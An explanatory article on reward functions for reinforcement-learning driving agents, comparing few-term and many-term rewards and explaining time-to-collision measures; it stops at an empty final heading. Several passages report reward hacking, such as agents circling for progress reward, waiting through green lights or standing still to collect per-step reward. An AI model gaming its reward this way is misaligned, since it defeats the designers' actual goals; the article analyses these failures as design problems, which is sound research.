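# Coarse and fine reward functions for driving agents, and the use of time-to-collision thresholds

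## What is a reward function for a driving agent, and what makes it coarse or fine?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher scores. In self-driving research, the agent controls a vehicle, usually a simulated one at first, because an untrained agent crashes often and simulated crashes don't injure anyone. The reward function is the rule that turns events on the road into scores. Designers write this rule, and they differ on how much to include. Some score little more than arriving, crashing and leaving the road, while others add terms for lane position, speed, smoothness and the distance to other cars.

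*Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Isele, Rahimi and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent trained to drive a car through intersections without traffic signals. The car starts from a standstill, and the simulator advances in steps of 0.2 seconds. At each step the agent observes the position, heading and speed of the surrounding cars, then picks an action. In the simplest version it can only wait or go. The policy is the mapping the agent learns from observations to actions. The reward function has three terms: −0.01 at every step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting through the intersection. A drive ends on success, on a collision, or after 100 steps (20 seconds).

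The sum of the rewards over one drive is the return. The trained wait-or-go agent took about 5.2 seconds on average to turn left, which is 26 steps, so a typical successful turn has a return of 1 − 0.26 = 0.74. A drive that ends in a collision at the thirteenth step has a return of −10.13, and one in which the car never sets off has a return of −1. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over all the traffic the car might meet. Training runs many drives, estimates how well the current policy does, and adjusts it. This agent was trained on 250,000 simulated drives for each type of intersection.

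In practice most algorithms discount rewards by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where γ is a number slightly below 1, so that earlier rewards count for more. With γ = 0.99, the +1 at the end of the left turn shrinks to 0.78, and the return of the whole drive falls from 0.74 to about 0.55. The effect of γ over a given time depends on the length of a step. At five steps a second, a reward five seconds away keeps 78% of its value, but at thirty steps a second it keeps only 22%. Papers often omit such details. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined ten driving papers closely and found that only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, end conditions and step length. They had to ask the researchers behind the other nine for the missing details.

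### What the terms score

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the terms of published driving rewards into four groups: safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. (They set aside terms whose only purpose is to help the algorithm learn, for instance by encouraging exploration.)

The simplest safety term is a fixed penalty for any collision, which is the same for a scrape in a car park as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. Some designers therefore increase the penalty with impact speed. Others also penalise near misses, often using time-to-collision (TTC), the number of seconds until contact if neither road user changes speed or course. Progress terms reward arrival, or the distance covered or speed reached at each step. Comfort terms penalise hard acceleration, sharp steering and jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration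 changes; nine of the reviewed publications have no comfort term. Most of the rules terms that Abouelazm and colleagues found concern staying in the lane and keeping to the speed limit, and only one publication scores right of way.

The designer then adds the terms up, usually with a weight on each. For example, *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses a weighted sum over the same four groups. Its rule terms penalise running red lights, driving against the lane direction, speeding and reversing.

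The boundaries between the groups are somewhat loose. Abouelazm and colleagues classify staying in the lane under traffic rules, whereas Knox and colleagues treat a penalty for straying from the lane's centre as a hint about how to drive. Both readings seem fair, since drivers are generally required by law to keep to a lane but not to its exact middle.

### Three meanings of "coarse"

A reward function can be coarse because it has few terms, because its feedback comes only at rare events, or because its terms distinguish only yes from no. These properties vary independently, although people often run them together. Take timing and grading first. All four terms below come from rewards that Knox and colleagues reproduce in their appendix:

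| | Yes or no | Graded |
|---|---|---|
| At a rare event | −10 for any collision | −1000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision at speed v, in metres per second |
| At every step | −0.1 if the car's acceleration is not zero, otherwise 0 | the car's speed along the track |

The number of terms in a reward is separate from how coarse or fine its feedback is. One version of a racing agent was trained with only the speed term in the lower right corner, which gave graded feedback thirty times a second. A reward that only penalises collisions also has a single term, but its feedback is rare and all-or-nothing. *DriveMind* (2025) includes two baseline agents with a collision-only reward, and they learn to drive at close to zero speed or to stay where they are. The paper attributes this to the lack of any reward for moving forward, which is a gap in what the reward scores as well as in how often it does so.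 A reward with many terms can still be coarse. One of the rewards in Knox and colleagues' appendix has five terms, and three of them are fixed penalties for hitting something, touching the pavement or crossing into the oncoming lane.

The terms "coarse-grained" and "fine-grained" have no settled meaning for driving rewards. *An End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for the Long-term Short-term Planning* (2020) comes closest to using them to distinguish rewards with few terms from rewards with many. It defines a "course-grained" reward (the paper's spelling) for highway driving and adds a finer one that scores speed and lane changes. A lane change earns a bonus if it increases the car's speed by at least 1 m/s and a penalty if it doesn't. *FlowR2A* (2026) uses "coarse" for a reward that combines separate measures into one. It describes a single overall driving score as too coarse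 to guide a planner and supplies eight sub-scores alongside it. It also replaces a yes-or-no label for time-to-collision (TTC) with a value at each time step, which makes the timing finer too.

Outside driving, the meanings of "coarse" and "fine" differ further. In *ToolRL* (2025), which trains language models to call software tools, a coarse reward treats the tool's name and its parameters as one unit. *Dual-Granularity Contrastive Reward via Generated Episodic Guidance for Efficient Embodied RL* (2026), on robot arms, calls a reward coarse if it follows rough similarity to a demonstration video and fine if it depends on passing a strict threshold, which is almost the reverse of the graded-versus-binary sense. Within driving, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies the words to actions, calling "change lane" coarse and a steering angle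 fine.

Driving researchers more often call rewards "simple" and "complex" than "coarse" and "fine", or call the more detailed reward "shaped". *CaRL* (2025), for example, has "Simple Rewards" in its subtitle. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trains two agents with the same network and different rewards. The simple reward scores collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal. The complex one adds comfort, alignment with the lane, position within it, speed, reversing and elapsed time. It also weights collisions and leaving the road six times as heavily (3.0 against 0.5), so a difference between the two agents may not be due to the number of terms.

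For traffic rules, the number of terms matters most, because a rule without a term has no direct effect on the return, however often or finely the other terms give feedback. From here on, a coarse-grained reward has few terms, mostly for outcomes such as progress, collision and leaving the road, and a fine-grained reward has many terms for particular rules, manoeuvres or driving habits.

### A three-term reward and a ten-term reward

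The intersection reward is about as coarse as a workable driving reward gets. *SceneFactory* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a finer one, with ten terms, used to train an agent in a simulator that runs hundreds of road scenes in parallel on one graphics processor. Four of the terms apply to events that end the agent's drive. The other six apply at every step, thirty times a second, for up to 50 seconds.

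| What happens | Isele and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | +1 | +45 |
| Collision | −10 | −6 |
| Rolling over, falling off the ground plane or drifting over 100 m from the start | no term | −10 |
| Touching the road edge | no term | −20 |
| Movement along the route | no term | +2 per metre, negative if backwards |
| Time passing | −0.01 per step | no term |
| Speed below 1 m/s | no term | −0.05 per step |
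| Good position and heading in the lane | no term | up to +0.08 per step |
| Straying far from the lane | no term | −0.5 per step |
| Short TTC to another vehicle | no term | up to −0.35 per step |
| Short TTC to the road edge | no term | up to −0.40 per step |

Zhu and colleagues report that tuning the weights "required extensive iteration", and the example of a parked car suggests why. A car parked squarely in its lane gains up to 0.08 at each step and loses 0.05 for idling. Before any TTC penalty, that leaves as much as 0.03 a step, or 45 over a full drive of 1,500 steps, which equals the reward for arriving. The agent still has better options, because discounting at 0.99 cuts those 45 points to about 3, and a single metre of progress earns 2. But this balance depends on weights that look harmless individually. A designer can check such balances by hand when the reward has three terms,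 but each added term brings more of them to check.

The difference in length also reflects a difference in the task. The intersection agent is given its path and controls only its timing or speed, so it needs no lane-keeping term. The SceneFactory agent controls the throttle, brake and steering, and has to learn to stay on the road. The wait-or-go intersection agent succeeded on 99.99% of left turns, and the SceneFactory agent reached 80.1% of its destinations on unfamiliar road layouts, but the difference in task is one reason not to read much into that gap.

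Neither reward, even the one with ten terms, has a term for traffic signals, speed limits, right of way or comfort. Most of SceneFactory's extra detail is about keeping the car moving, in its lane and clear of obstacles.

### Shaping and its risks

Zhu and colleagues call their six per-step terms shaping rewards. Reward shaping means adding reward for behaviour that the designer thinks will lead to good outcomes, to make learning easier. Without it, an agent that starts out driving at random may hardly ever arrive, and it learns nothing from a reward for arriving until it does. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 driving papers they surveyed. They count the three-term intersection reward among the four that clearly have none.

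The agent may collect the extra reward at the expense of the outcome. In one of the surveyed papers, racing cars that earned more for staying near the middle of the track kept to the middle, and so missed the fastest line through the bends. Earning high reward through behaviour that the designer did not want is usually called reward hacking. A standard example is an agent that drives in circles to collect a progress reward repeatedly. Knox and colleagues dislike the term because it implies that the agent is at fault, when it is correctly optimising a flawed function. Goodhart's law is the general form of the problem: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Some shaping methods are proven to leave the best policies unchanged, but Knox and colleagues found no discussion of such a guarantee for any of the eight shaped rewards they studied in detail.

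### Simulators and scores

Returns from different reward functions are not comparable. A return of 0.74 is close to the best possible in the intersection task but would be poor in SceneFactory, where an agent earns more than that for half a metre of progress. Researchers who want to compare agents therefore need a common simulator and a common score. They often use the CARLA simulator. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 papers that use it. CARLA is open-source software built on a video-game engine, and it simulates towns and highways, traffic lights and stop signs, changing weather, cameras and laser scanners. nuPlan is a benchmark for planning, which means choosing where the car should go next. It combines recorded expert driving with simulated road users, and it runs in a closed loop, so the agent's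 choices affect what happens next.

In CARLA, route completion is the percentage of the set route that the agent drives. The driving score multiplies that percentage by a factor that starts at 1 and falls with each infraction, such as a collision or a red-light violation. An agent that covers 90% of its route with a factor of 0.6 scores 54. Researchers use the driving score to evaluate trained agents, whose reward functions may be quite different. For example, running a red light lowers an agent's score even if its reward function had no term for red lights.

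## Why do designers leave most traffic rules out of the reward?

In their tally of reward terms in CARLA research, Delavari and colleagues list 26 papers with a reward for reaching the goal and only five with a term for braking. Papers on driving agents usually don't explain what they leave out of the reward, so the reasons come mostly from researchers who write about reward design itself. The usual argument for a short reward is that every term competes with every other, and that training will find trade-offs between them that the designer didn't intend.

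### The price of an extra term

A reward function combines its terms into one number, so it sets a trade-off between every two of them. The intersection reward of Isele and colleagues subtracts 10 for a collision and 0.05 for each second on the road, which makes one collision equivalent to 200 seconds of delay. With three terms, a designer has three trade-offs to check. With n terms there are n(n − 1)/2, so ten terms give 45. Ten weights determine all 45, which makes them harder to tune because changing one weight to correct one trade-off shifts eight others.

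*Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) uses a CARLA reward with at least ten weighted terms. The reward subtracts 500 for a collision and 20 for each time step in the wrong lane, and adds 200 for arrival. A collision is therefore as bad as 25 steps in the wrong lane, and ten such steps cancel the reward for arriving. The drive also ends if the car persists in the wrong lane, which limits the total penalty. Perhaps 25 is a sensible figure, but a designer could not confirm that from a traffic code or accident statistics.

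Abouelazm and colleagues make the same complaint about weights in general, and add that the best weights may differ between manoeuvres. Designers therefore tune by trial and error. The researchers behind eight driving papers told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight groups had written down a weighted sum, trained an agent, watched it drive, and revised the weights or terms until they were satisfied. Knox and colleagues warn that the result may suit only the algorithm, scenes and length of training used during tuning. Any later comparison between algorithms will also favour the one used to tune the reward.

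In *DriveMind*, one baseline agent was rewarded for progress and overtaking, and it drove too aggressively and had more collisions. Another, whose reward was built around smooth driving, was often too cautious because its large safety penalties outweighed the other terms in its reward.

The number of pairs somewhat overstates the difficulty, because many pairs of terms rarely matter at the same time. Omitting a term also has a drawback. It spares the designer from tuning the term's weight, but it sets that weight to zero, which is an extreme value. Knox and colleagues, following an earlier argument by Amodei and colleagues, treat an omission as a statement of indifference. If a reward has no term for red lights, any saving of time, however small, justifies running one unless the added risk of a collision outweighs it.

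Leaving a rule out of the reward does the least harm when another term already covers what the rule is meant to prevent. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward that penalises both collisions and repair bills, which counts the damage to the car twice. Leaving a rule out does more harm when no other term covers it. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* reports that its simple three-term reward needed almost no tuning, but also says that this reward ignores comfort and lane alignment.

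### Outcomes and instructions

Standard textbook advice also favours using few reward terms. Russell and Norvig, in their textbook on artificial intelligence, advise designers to measure whether the agent achieves what they want in the environment, rather than whether it behaves as they think it should. Sutton and Barto agree in their textbook on reinforcement learning, and suggest putting knowledge about good behaviour in the agent's initial policy or initial estimates of future return rather than in the reward.

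Of the 19 driving papers that Knox and colleagues surveyed, 13 clearly go against this advice by using reward shaping, and another two arguably do. These rewards encourage behaviours such as overtaking, keeping away from other vehicles, and steering straight at all times. None of the eight papers whose shaped rewards they studied in detail states which terms measure the real goal and which are hints, and only three report the return. In the other five, a reader can't easily tell whether an agent drove badly because it failed to maximise its reward or because maximising the reward led to bad driving.

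One surveyed reward penalises every lane change, which discourages weaving on an ordinary drive. But if a pedestrian near the kerb is behaving unpredictably and the next lane is free, a careful driver would move over. An agent with this reward stays in its lane until the probability of a collision from staying, multiplied by the collision penalty, exceeds the lane-change penalty, so it doesn't move over when that probability is small.

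Terms for real costs can have a similar effect. A fuel term discourages hard acceleration, even when accelerating would get the car out of danger. But Knox and colleagues distinguish such terms from a penalty on lane changes. Fuel costs money, so giving up a little safety margin to save a lot of fuel could be worthwhile at the right weights, and with those weights fuel would almost never determine whether the car crashes. A lane change does no harm in itself, so an agent that gives up something of value to avoid one gains nothing in return.

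This argument applies less clearly to traffic rules. Knox and colleagues list "obeying the law", along with collisions and travel time, among the things a full measure of driving might cover. On that view, running a red light is an undesirable outcome, and including a reward term for it follows the textbook advice. Stop signs are a harder case because the rule prescribes a manner of driving (coming to a complete halt) even when the junction is empty. The advice therefore gives designers a good reason to leave driving tips out of the reward, but a much weaker reason to leave out traffic laws.

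### Rules with exceptions

Traffic rules also conflict with one another and with safety. A driver may have to cross a solid line to get around a fallen branch, or briefly exceed the speed limit to avoid a collision. Abouelazm and colleagues found no reward with a mechanism to comply with several laws at once or to relax one when another matters more. None of the rewards they reviewed strictly enforces a speed limit; they increase the penalty as the speed rises further above the limit. If the reward is a plain sum, designers have to choose weights that settle every such conflict in advance, for all situations.

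Traffic rules also vary by place. Knox and colleagues note that values, preferences and driving culture differ between regions, and that a taxi firm, for example, has different interests from a private owner. Ideally, a designer would write many reward functions, or one that takes the setting as an input. Some rules, such as yielding, are hard even to check in a simulator.

These are reasons to give a rule term exceptions and a local version. They don't show that leaving the term out is better than including a crude one. For any particular rule, settling that would require comparing an agent trained with the crude term to one trained without it.

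### The Roach reward and the green light

Early reinforcement learning for driving used simple rewards, such as forward speed, and ended the drive at any infraction. According to *CaRL*, this worked only on roads without other traffic. Isele and colleagues' intersection agent is a partial exception, though it only had to decide when to go. From 2020, the leading CARLA agents switched to detailed rewards that compare the car's speed, position and heading at each step with desired values. The best known of these agents is Roach (2021).

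Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PlanRL*, write out a reward of the Roach type for an agent of their own. It has five terms:

| Term | Reward at each step |
|---|---|
| Speed | 1 − \|v − v*\| / 6, where v is the car's speed and v* the desired speed, in metres per second |
| Position | −½ for each metre from the centreline of the route |
| Heading | −1 for each radian of error |
| Steering | −0.1 if the steering command changes by more than 0.01 |
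| End of the drive | −1 − v for a collision or traffic infraction, −1 for leaving the route or getting stuck |

Much of the reward's detail is in the target speed v*, which is calculated with hand-written rules from nearby vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights and stop signs. At a red light, v* is 0. The reward therefore includes a small rule-based driver, and the agent gets the most reward by copying it. The Tübingen group object that the rules are imperfect, so an agent that drives better than the rule-based driver will get less reward.

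They also found that agents trained on the Roach reward sometimes learned to wait at green lights. A car standing at a red light has exactly the desired speed, v*, so it earns the maximum reward of 1 per step. When the light turns green, v* rises and the standing car earns close to nothing. But CARLA's lights are often red for a long time and green only briefly, so the car can wait through the green and go back to earning 1 per step without risking a collision.

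A rough calculation shows when an agent gains by waiting at a green light until it turns red. Assume ten steps a second, a discount factor of 0.99 and a green phase of five seconds (an invented figure). Waiting earns nothing for 50 steps and the maximum afterwards, so it is worth 0.99^50, or about 61%, of a perfect drive. An agent that strays 80 cm from the centreline on average, but otherwise drives perfectly, earns 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 per step by driving on, so it does slightly better by waiting. Waiting stops being worthwhile as the agent's driving improves, which fits what the Tübingen group saw. The behaviour was clear after about two million samples (recorded time steps) and later disappeared in many training runs. Even so, a fully trained agent slowed from 4 to 3 m/s as it approached a green light and sped up to 5 m/s once past it, presumably because slowing improved its chance of catching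 the next red.

A second fault comes from treating a suggested route as a rule. A route-finding program picks the lane in advance, and the drive ends if the car strays more than 3.5 metres from it. On a multi-lane road, the agent therefore has to change lanes at fixed points, regardless of traffic. It may have to stop on a fast road to wait for a gap, but often it changes lanes without stopping and hits a car in the other lane. The lane-change penalty has the opposite effect, but in both cases the reward fixes a manoeuvre that the agent should choose according to the traffic.

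### One source of reward

The Tübingen group's alternative pays for a single thing, progress along the route:

r = RC × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car covers in the current time step. Each p is a soft penalty, a factor between 0 and 1 that equals 1 while the car meets some condition. Hard penalties end the drive and can add a small deduction, T, which is 1 for a collision or running a red light and 0 otherwise. T is small because a large deduction would teach an untrained agent not to set off.

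Suppose the route is 1 km long and the car covers one metre in a step, so RC is 0.1. If it is 4 km/h over the speed limit, the speeding factor is 0.5. If it is also a quarter of the way from the lane's centre to the marking, the position factor is 0.75. The reward is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.0375.

The group used the reward in two simulators, with these penalties:

| Condition | CARLA | nuPlan |
|---|---|---|
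| Collision | ends the drive | ends the drive |
| Leaving the drivable area | ends the drive | ends the drive |
| Running a red light | ends the drive | no term |
| Passing a stop sign without a full stop | ends the drive | no term |
| Over 30 m from the route | ends the drive | no term |
| Below 0.1 m/s for over 90 seconds | ends the drive | no term |
| On the pavement or in oncoming lanes | factor 0 | factor 0 |
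| Away from the lane's centre | factor falls to 0 at the marking | same, after the first 0.5 m |
| Speeding | factor falls to 0 at 8 km/h over | same |
| Collision predicted within one second | factor 0.5 for the next 500 steps | factor 0.5 until the drive ends |
| Breaking k of six comfort limits | factor 1 − k/12 for the next 500 steps | same factor until the drive ends, with tighter limits |

In CARLA, this "simple" reward has eleven conditions besides progress, including several traffic rules. It is simple in how its parts combine. A stationary car earns nothing, however well placed it is. The designer can also check each factor against progress on its own. At 34 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, the car covers ground 13% faster but gets credit for only half of it, so speeding like this doesn't increase the reward, whatever the other factors are. The reward still implicitly weighs penalties against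 each other. In CARLA, one predicted collision halves the reward for the next 500 steps, the same cut as for driving 4 km/h too fast throughout all 500.

The first of the group's three stated design principles is that the total reward is finite. A complete route is worth 100, and waiting or circling can't add to it, which directly addresses the green-light problem. The Roach reward, by contrast, gives up to 1 per step for as long as the drive lasts.

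The second principle repeats the textbook advice to specify what to do and leave out how to do it. The reward contains no rule-based driver, but its fine-grained factor for lane position fits this principle poorly, since Knox and colleagues count such terms as shaping. The Tübingen group kept the factor because the progress and collision terms didn't teach agents about lanes, and agents trained without it used the whole road surface.

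Under the third principle, the behaviour that maximises the reward should also maximise the benchmark's score. This is probably the most practical reason designers leave rules out, because a reward that follows the principle omits the rules the benchmark doesn't score. CARLA's driving score counts red lights and stop signs, so the CARLA version of the reward has terms for them. The group dropped both terms for nuPlan, partly because its score doesn't count them. In addition, nuPlan's recordings regularly show human drivers crossing red lights and stop lines, partly because of labelling errors, so no agent could both match the recordings and obey the rules.

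### The mini-batch comparison

To compare the two rewards, the Tübingen group trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that alternates between collecting a stretch of driving and adjusting the policy in several small steps. Each adjustment averages over a mini-batch of recorded time steps. The group then tested the agents on longest6 v2, a set of 36 CARLA routes of one to two kilometres with between 5 and 21 staged hazards on each. The figures are driving scores averaged over five training runs, with the standard deviation between runs:

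| | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach reward | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL reward | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

At the smaller size, the detailed reward scores 13 points higher than the simple one, which supports the designers who adopted it, since frequent feedback does help an agent learn. At the larger size, the detailed reward fails almost completely, while the simple reward gains 17 points.

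The group's hypothesis, which they didn't test separately, is that the agent gets stuck in a local optimum, a policy that every small change makes worse although a very different policy would be much better. With the Roach reward, that policy is to stay still. On a clear road, a stationary car in the middle of its lane scores about 0 on every term. If it moves at v metres per second, it gains v/6 from the speed term but loses half a point for each metre it strays from the centreline. At 3 m/s, one metre of drift cancels the gain, and 3.5 metres of drift ends the drive with a penalty, so an agent that can't steer yet scores better by not moving. A small mini-batch gives noisy adjustments, which may push the agent out of this policy by accident, while a larger one averages the noise away.

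Another possible explanation is that the agent with the Roach reward needed more training. The group enlarged the mini-batch by collecting four times as much driving before each round of adjustments. If the total stayed at ten million samples, as it seems to have done, the large-batch agents had only a quarter as many adjustments. By the end of training, the agent with the Roach reward had begun to accelerate but hadn't learned to steer, which fits slow learning as well as being stuck. The agent with the simple reward improved with the same number of adjustments, so the simple reward's advantage at this batch size and amount of driving is real. It's unclear whether the agent with the Roach reward would have recovered with longer training.

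### How much of the gain is due to the reward?

Large mini-batches matter because they let many simulators feed one agent. With 128 copies of CARLA running in parallel and a mini-batch of 16,384, the Tübingen group trained on 300 million samples in a week, on a single server with eight graphics processors. Earlier PPO agents for driving had used between one and ten million. Going from 10 to 300 million samples raised the driving score from 31 to 64, against 22 for Roach with its original settings. The 42-point lead over Roach is the headline comparison, but the reward is only one of several things that changed along the way:

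| Stage | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Roach with its original training settings | 22 |
| Faster training settings, and a different way of reading out actions | 34 |
| CaRL reward and a mini-batch of 1,024 | 38 |
| Changes to the network and the training procedure | 41 |
| Wider view, with the planned lane shown only at junctions | 31 |
| 300 million samples and a mini-batch of 16,384 | 64 |

Better settings added 12 points with the Roach reward still in place. Switching to the simple reward, along with the mini-batch size that suits it, added 4, which is within the spread between training runs. Training at a larger scale added 33. The main argument for the simple reward is therefore that it made this scale possible. That is plausible given the collapse at a mini-batch size of 1,024, but the group didn't train the Roach reward on 300 million samples at any batch size, or try to fix its standing-still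 problem first.

PDM-Lite, a hand-written, rule-based driver, still did better than CaRL, scoring 73 on the same routes. It has an unfair advantage because it reads from the simulator which hazard is coming and applies a special rule for it. It also drives more slowly, averaging 12.5 km/h against CaRL's 16.4. An agent trained to imitate PDM-Lite scored 62, only two points below CaRL, which was trained by reinforcement learning with a short reward.

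On nuPlan, the CaRL agent scored 91.3 when the surrounding traffic replayed its recorded movements and 90.6 when it reacted to the agent. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, scored 92.8 and 92.1. The researchers then trained a second agent with a reward that added terms for progress, time-to-collision, speeding and comfort, weighted as in nuPlan's own score. That agent scored 93.9 and 93.1, beating PDM-Closed in both kinds of traffic. The paper's best nuPlan result thus came from a weighted sum, the kind of reward the researchers argue against. The second agent also had twice as many samples, which may account for some of the improvement.

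The additive reward worked in nuPlan because the agent can't settle into standing still. Each drive starts with the car already moving at the recorded human driver's speed, and replayed traffic may hit a stopped car from behind. In CARLA, the agent can stay stopped, and the same reward did worse in early trials. The danger of adding reward terms seems to depend on whether the agent can easily collect them without driving.

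The simple reward needed an addition in nuPlan. Drives last a fixed 15 seconds, so an agent that finished its route early had nothing more to earn and no reason to avoid a crash. The group added a constant bonus for every step without a terminal infraction. This bonus accounts for 60 of the 100 points available in a drive, and covering the route accounts for the other 40.

nuPlan scores may be a poor measure of how well a planner handles other traffic. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* reports that a planner which follows the lane and checks 15 candidate paths for collisions clearly beats CaRL on the same test. The paper's own agent, trained with a three-term reward, outscored the rule-based planner PDM by 46.7 to 24.0 on a harder set of 1,000 scenes with dense traffic, but lost 58.8 to 63.7 on randomly chosen scenes. These scores include comfort and lane-keeping, which the agent's reward ignored.

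The choice of algorithm may also matter. PPO adds up rewards over a long stretch of driving, so it can connect an action with a result many steps later. Methods based on Q-learning update each estimate mainly from the next one, and the Tübingen group expects that these methods might learn poorly from a reward that provides so little guidance. The group tested only PPO, at speeds up to 80 km/h, in towns where the agent had also trained.

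### Later results

Nobody appears to have repeated the mini-batch comparison by October 2026, but several later papers are relevant to it. *CLEAR* (2026) refines a driving model that uses images and language, with a reward that has the same form as CaRL's, including soft factors and penalties that end the drive. This suggests the form is useful beyond the original agent. However, *CLEAR* does not compare rewards with few terms to rewards with many, and it again trains with a version of PPO.

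Lim and colleagues instead kept the five-term reward. Their agent outputs a target acceleration and a sideways offset, which a separate planner uses to build a smooth path. They report driving scores 5% and 11% above earlier learned agents on two CARLA benchmarks. Their agent also did better than CaRL's released agent, though they acknowledge that this comparison isn't entirely fair. Their result shows that a Roach-type reward can still produce a strong agent if the designer changes what the agent controls, but it doesn't show what the reward itself contributed.

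*CAR-VLA* (2026) provides some direct evidence for adding reward terms. It refines a model that has already learned to drive from examples. With only the basic driving reward and a term for correctly formatted output, refinement lowered the model's overall score by 1.3 points to 87.2. Its progress score rose from 86.3 to 93.5, but its scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe TTC each fell by between 1.1 and 1.5 points. Adding a geometry term raised the overall score to 89.7 and mostly reversed the safety losses. Adding a term for reasoning quality as well raised the overall score to 90.3. Because the model could already drive before refinement, it had little chance of getting stuck at a standstill, the problem seen with the Roach reward.

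How a reward term is scaled can matter more than whether it is included. In *DriveMLP* (2026), removing the speed term lowered the nuPlan score from 90.4 to 87.4 with replayed traffic. Keeping every term but using an unscaled distance in one of them lowered the score to 50.5. The result of comparing a long reward with a short one can therefore depend on how carefully the designers scaled each term.

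### The case for more terms

Abouelazm and colleagues accept that summing reward terms causes problems, but they think the main faults of published rewards are missing terms and a failure to account for context. They argue that leaving out comfort harms the policy the agent learns, and that penalizing only collisions treats a near miss like a safe drive. They recommend adding a graded risk term, such as TTC, to the collision penalty. They also note that the rewards they reviewed consistently leave out fuel and other running costs.

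The more original part of Abouelazm and colleagues' argument is that rewards should depend on context. Many rewards set a fixed target speed, usually the limit, whatever the traffic or weather, and none of the reviewed papers adapts its reward to the driving situation. A reward designed for merging onto a motorway may work well there but fail in a town, and a single reward for everything may suit neither. Abouelazm and colleagues propose combining general objectives with terms for particular situations, and a way to switch between them. They also want the objectives ranked by priority, so that a large gain in comfort can't make up for a loss in safety. Formal encodings of traffic rules are one way to express this ranking.

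The review by Abouelazm and colleagues contains no experiments, so its claim that missing terms produce worse driving rests on argument. Some of its examples support leaving terms out. Two of the reviewed rewards penalise hard braking for comfort, which Abouelazm and colleagues note may conflict with safety. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) adds a little evidence for their claim. It compares three driving agents with the same network and training data but different rewards, and measures how much attention each network gives to different parts of the scene. The more the reward had to do with navigation, the more attention the agent gave to its planned path, with a twofold difference between the minimal and complete rewards. An agent may therefore learn to give less attention to things its reward leaves out, although attention inside a network is an uncertain guide to behaviour on the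 road.

The nuPlan results from Tübingen show a similar pattern for comfort. With replayed traffic, the CaRL agent scored 89.1 for comfort and the version with an additive comfort term scored 97.1, compared with 99.3 for the recorded human drives. Both rewards penalise speeding, and both agents scored above 98 on speed limits, compared with 96.5 for the humans. The group also had to change parts of the short reward when they moved it from CARLA to nuPlan. They widened the tolerance around the lane's centre because parked cars often force a driver off it, and tightened the comfort limits to match human data. Abouelazm and colleagues ask for this kind of adjustment to context, but the Tübingen group made the changes by hand, once for each simulator.

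## What does time-to-collision measure, and how are its thresholds chosen?

Designers who add a risk term to the collision penalty can measure risk by distance to other vehicles, time headway (the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the agent's speed) or time-to-collision (TTC). Abouelazm and colleagues favour TTC because, they argue, a small value occurs only in situations that demand an immediate response, whereas a short distance or headway may be harmless.

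For two vehicles in the same lane, TTC = d/Δv, where d is the gap between them and Δv is the closing speed. An agent driving at 20 m/s, 30 metres behind a car doing 14 m/s, closes the gap at 6 m/s and has a TTC of 5 seconds. The formula divides by zero if both drive at the same speed and gives a negative number if the car ahead is faster. In both cases the vehicles would never collide at their present speeds, so researchers usually treat TTC as infinite.

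Time-to-collision (TTC) measures how long drivers have left to brake, accelerate or steer before they would collide. It isn't really a forecast, since in most encounters at least one driver does one of these.

### Crossing paths and cut-ins

At a junction, the vehicles aren't in the same lane, so there is no single gap to divide by a closing speed. The usual extension projects both vehicles forward at constant velocity and finds when their outlines first overlap.

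An agent's car and another car, each 5 metres long and 2 metres wide, approach a right-angled crossing at 10 m/s. Their paths overlap in a square of 2 by 2 metres. The agent's front bumper is 30 metres from the square, so the agent enters it after 3.0 seconds and its rear bumper leaves after 3.7. If the other car is 35 metres away, it enters after 3.5 seconds, while the agent is still there, and the time-to-collision (TTC) is 3.5 seconds. If it is 38 metres away, it enters after 3.8 seconds and misses the agent, so the TTC is infinite. A difference of three metres therefore changes the TTC from a moderate value to one that indicates no risk, even though the cars miss each other by only a tenth of a second.

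The same projection works for a car that cuts in from the next lane. Alms, Couéraud and Wagner (2024), in *Perspectives on an ALKS model in SUMO*, derive the possible outcomes when neither vehicle changes its forward speed. (SUMO is an open-source traffic simulator.) Suppose the agent is 40 km/h faster than a car 20 metres ahead in the next lane, both cars are 5 metres long, and the other car has to move 1.6 metres sideways to reach the agent's path. The agent draws level with the other car's rear bumper after 1.8 seconds and is completely past it after 2.7. The outcome depends on how fast the other car moves sideways:

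| Sideways speed | Time to reach the agent's path | Outcome if nobody reacts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 1.6 s | It arrives just in front, and the agent hits it from behind 0.2 s later |
| 0.7 m/s | 2.3 s | The cars collide side to side |
| 0.5 m/s | 3.2 s | It ends up behind the agent |

The simple formula d/Δv gives 1.8 seconds in all three rows, including the harmless one.

Some rules for junctions use a cruder version of time-to-collision that projects the motion of only one vehicle. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (Elli and Weast, 2021) discusses a draft European rule for automated vehicles that cross a road with priority. Traffic on that road had to be more than 4 seconds from the point where the paths meet. For a car at 30 km/h, that is about 33 metres, even if the automated vehicle would clear that point well before the car arrived.

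### Counting near misses

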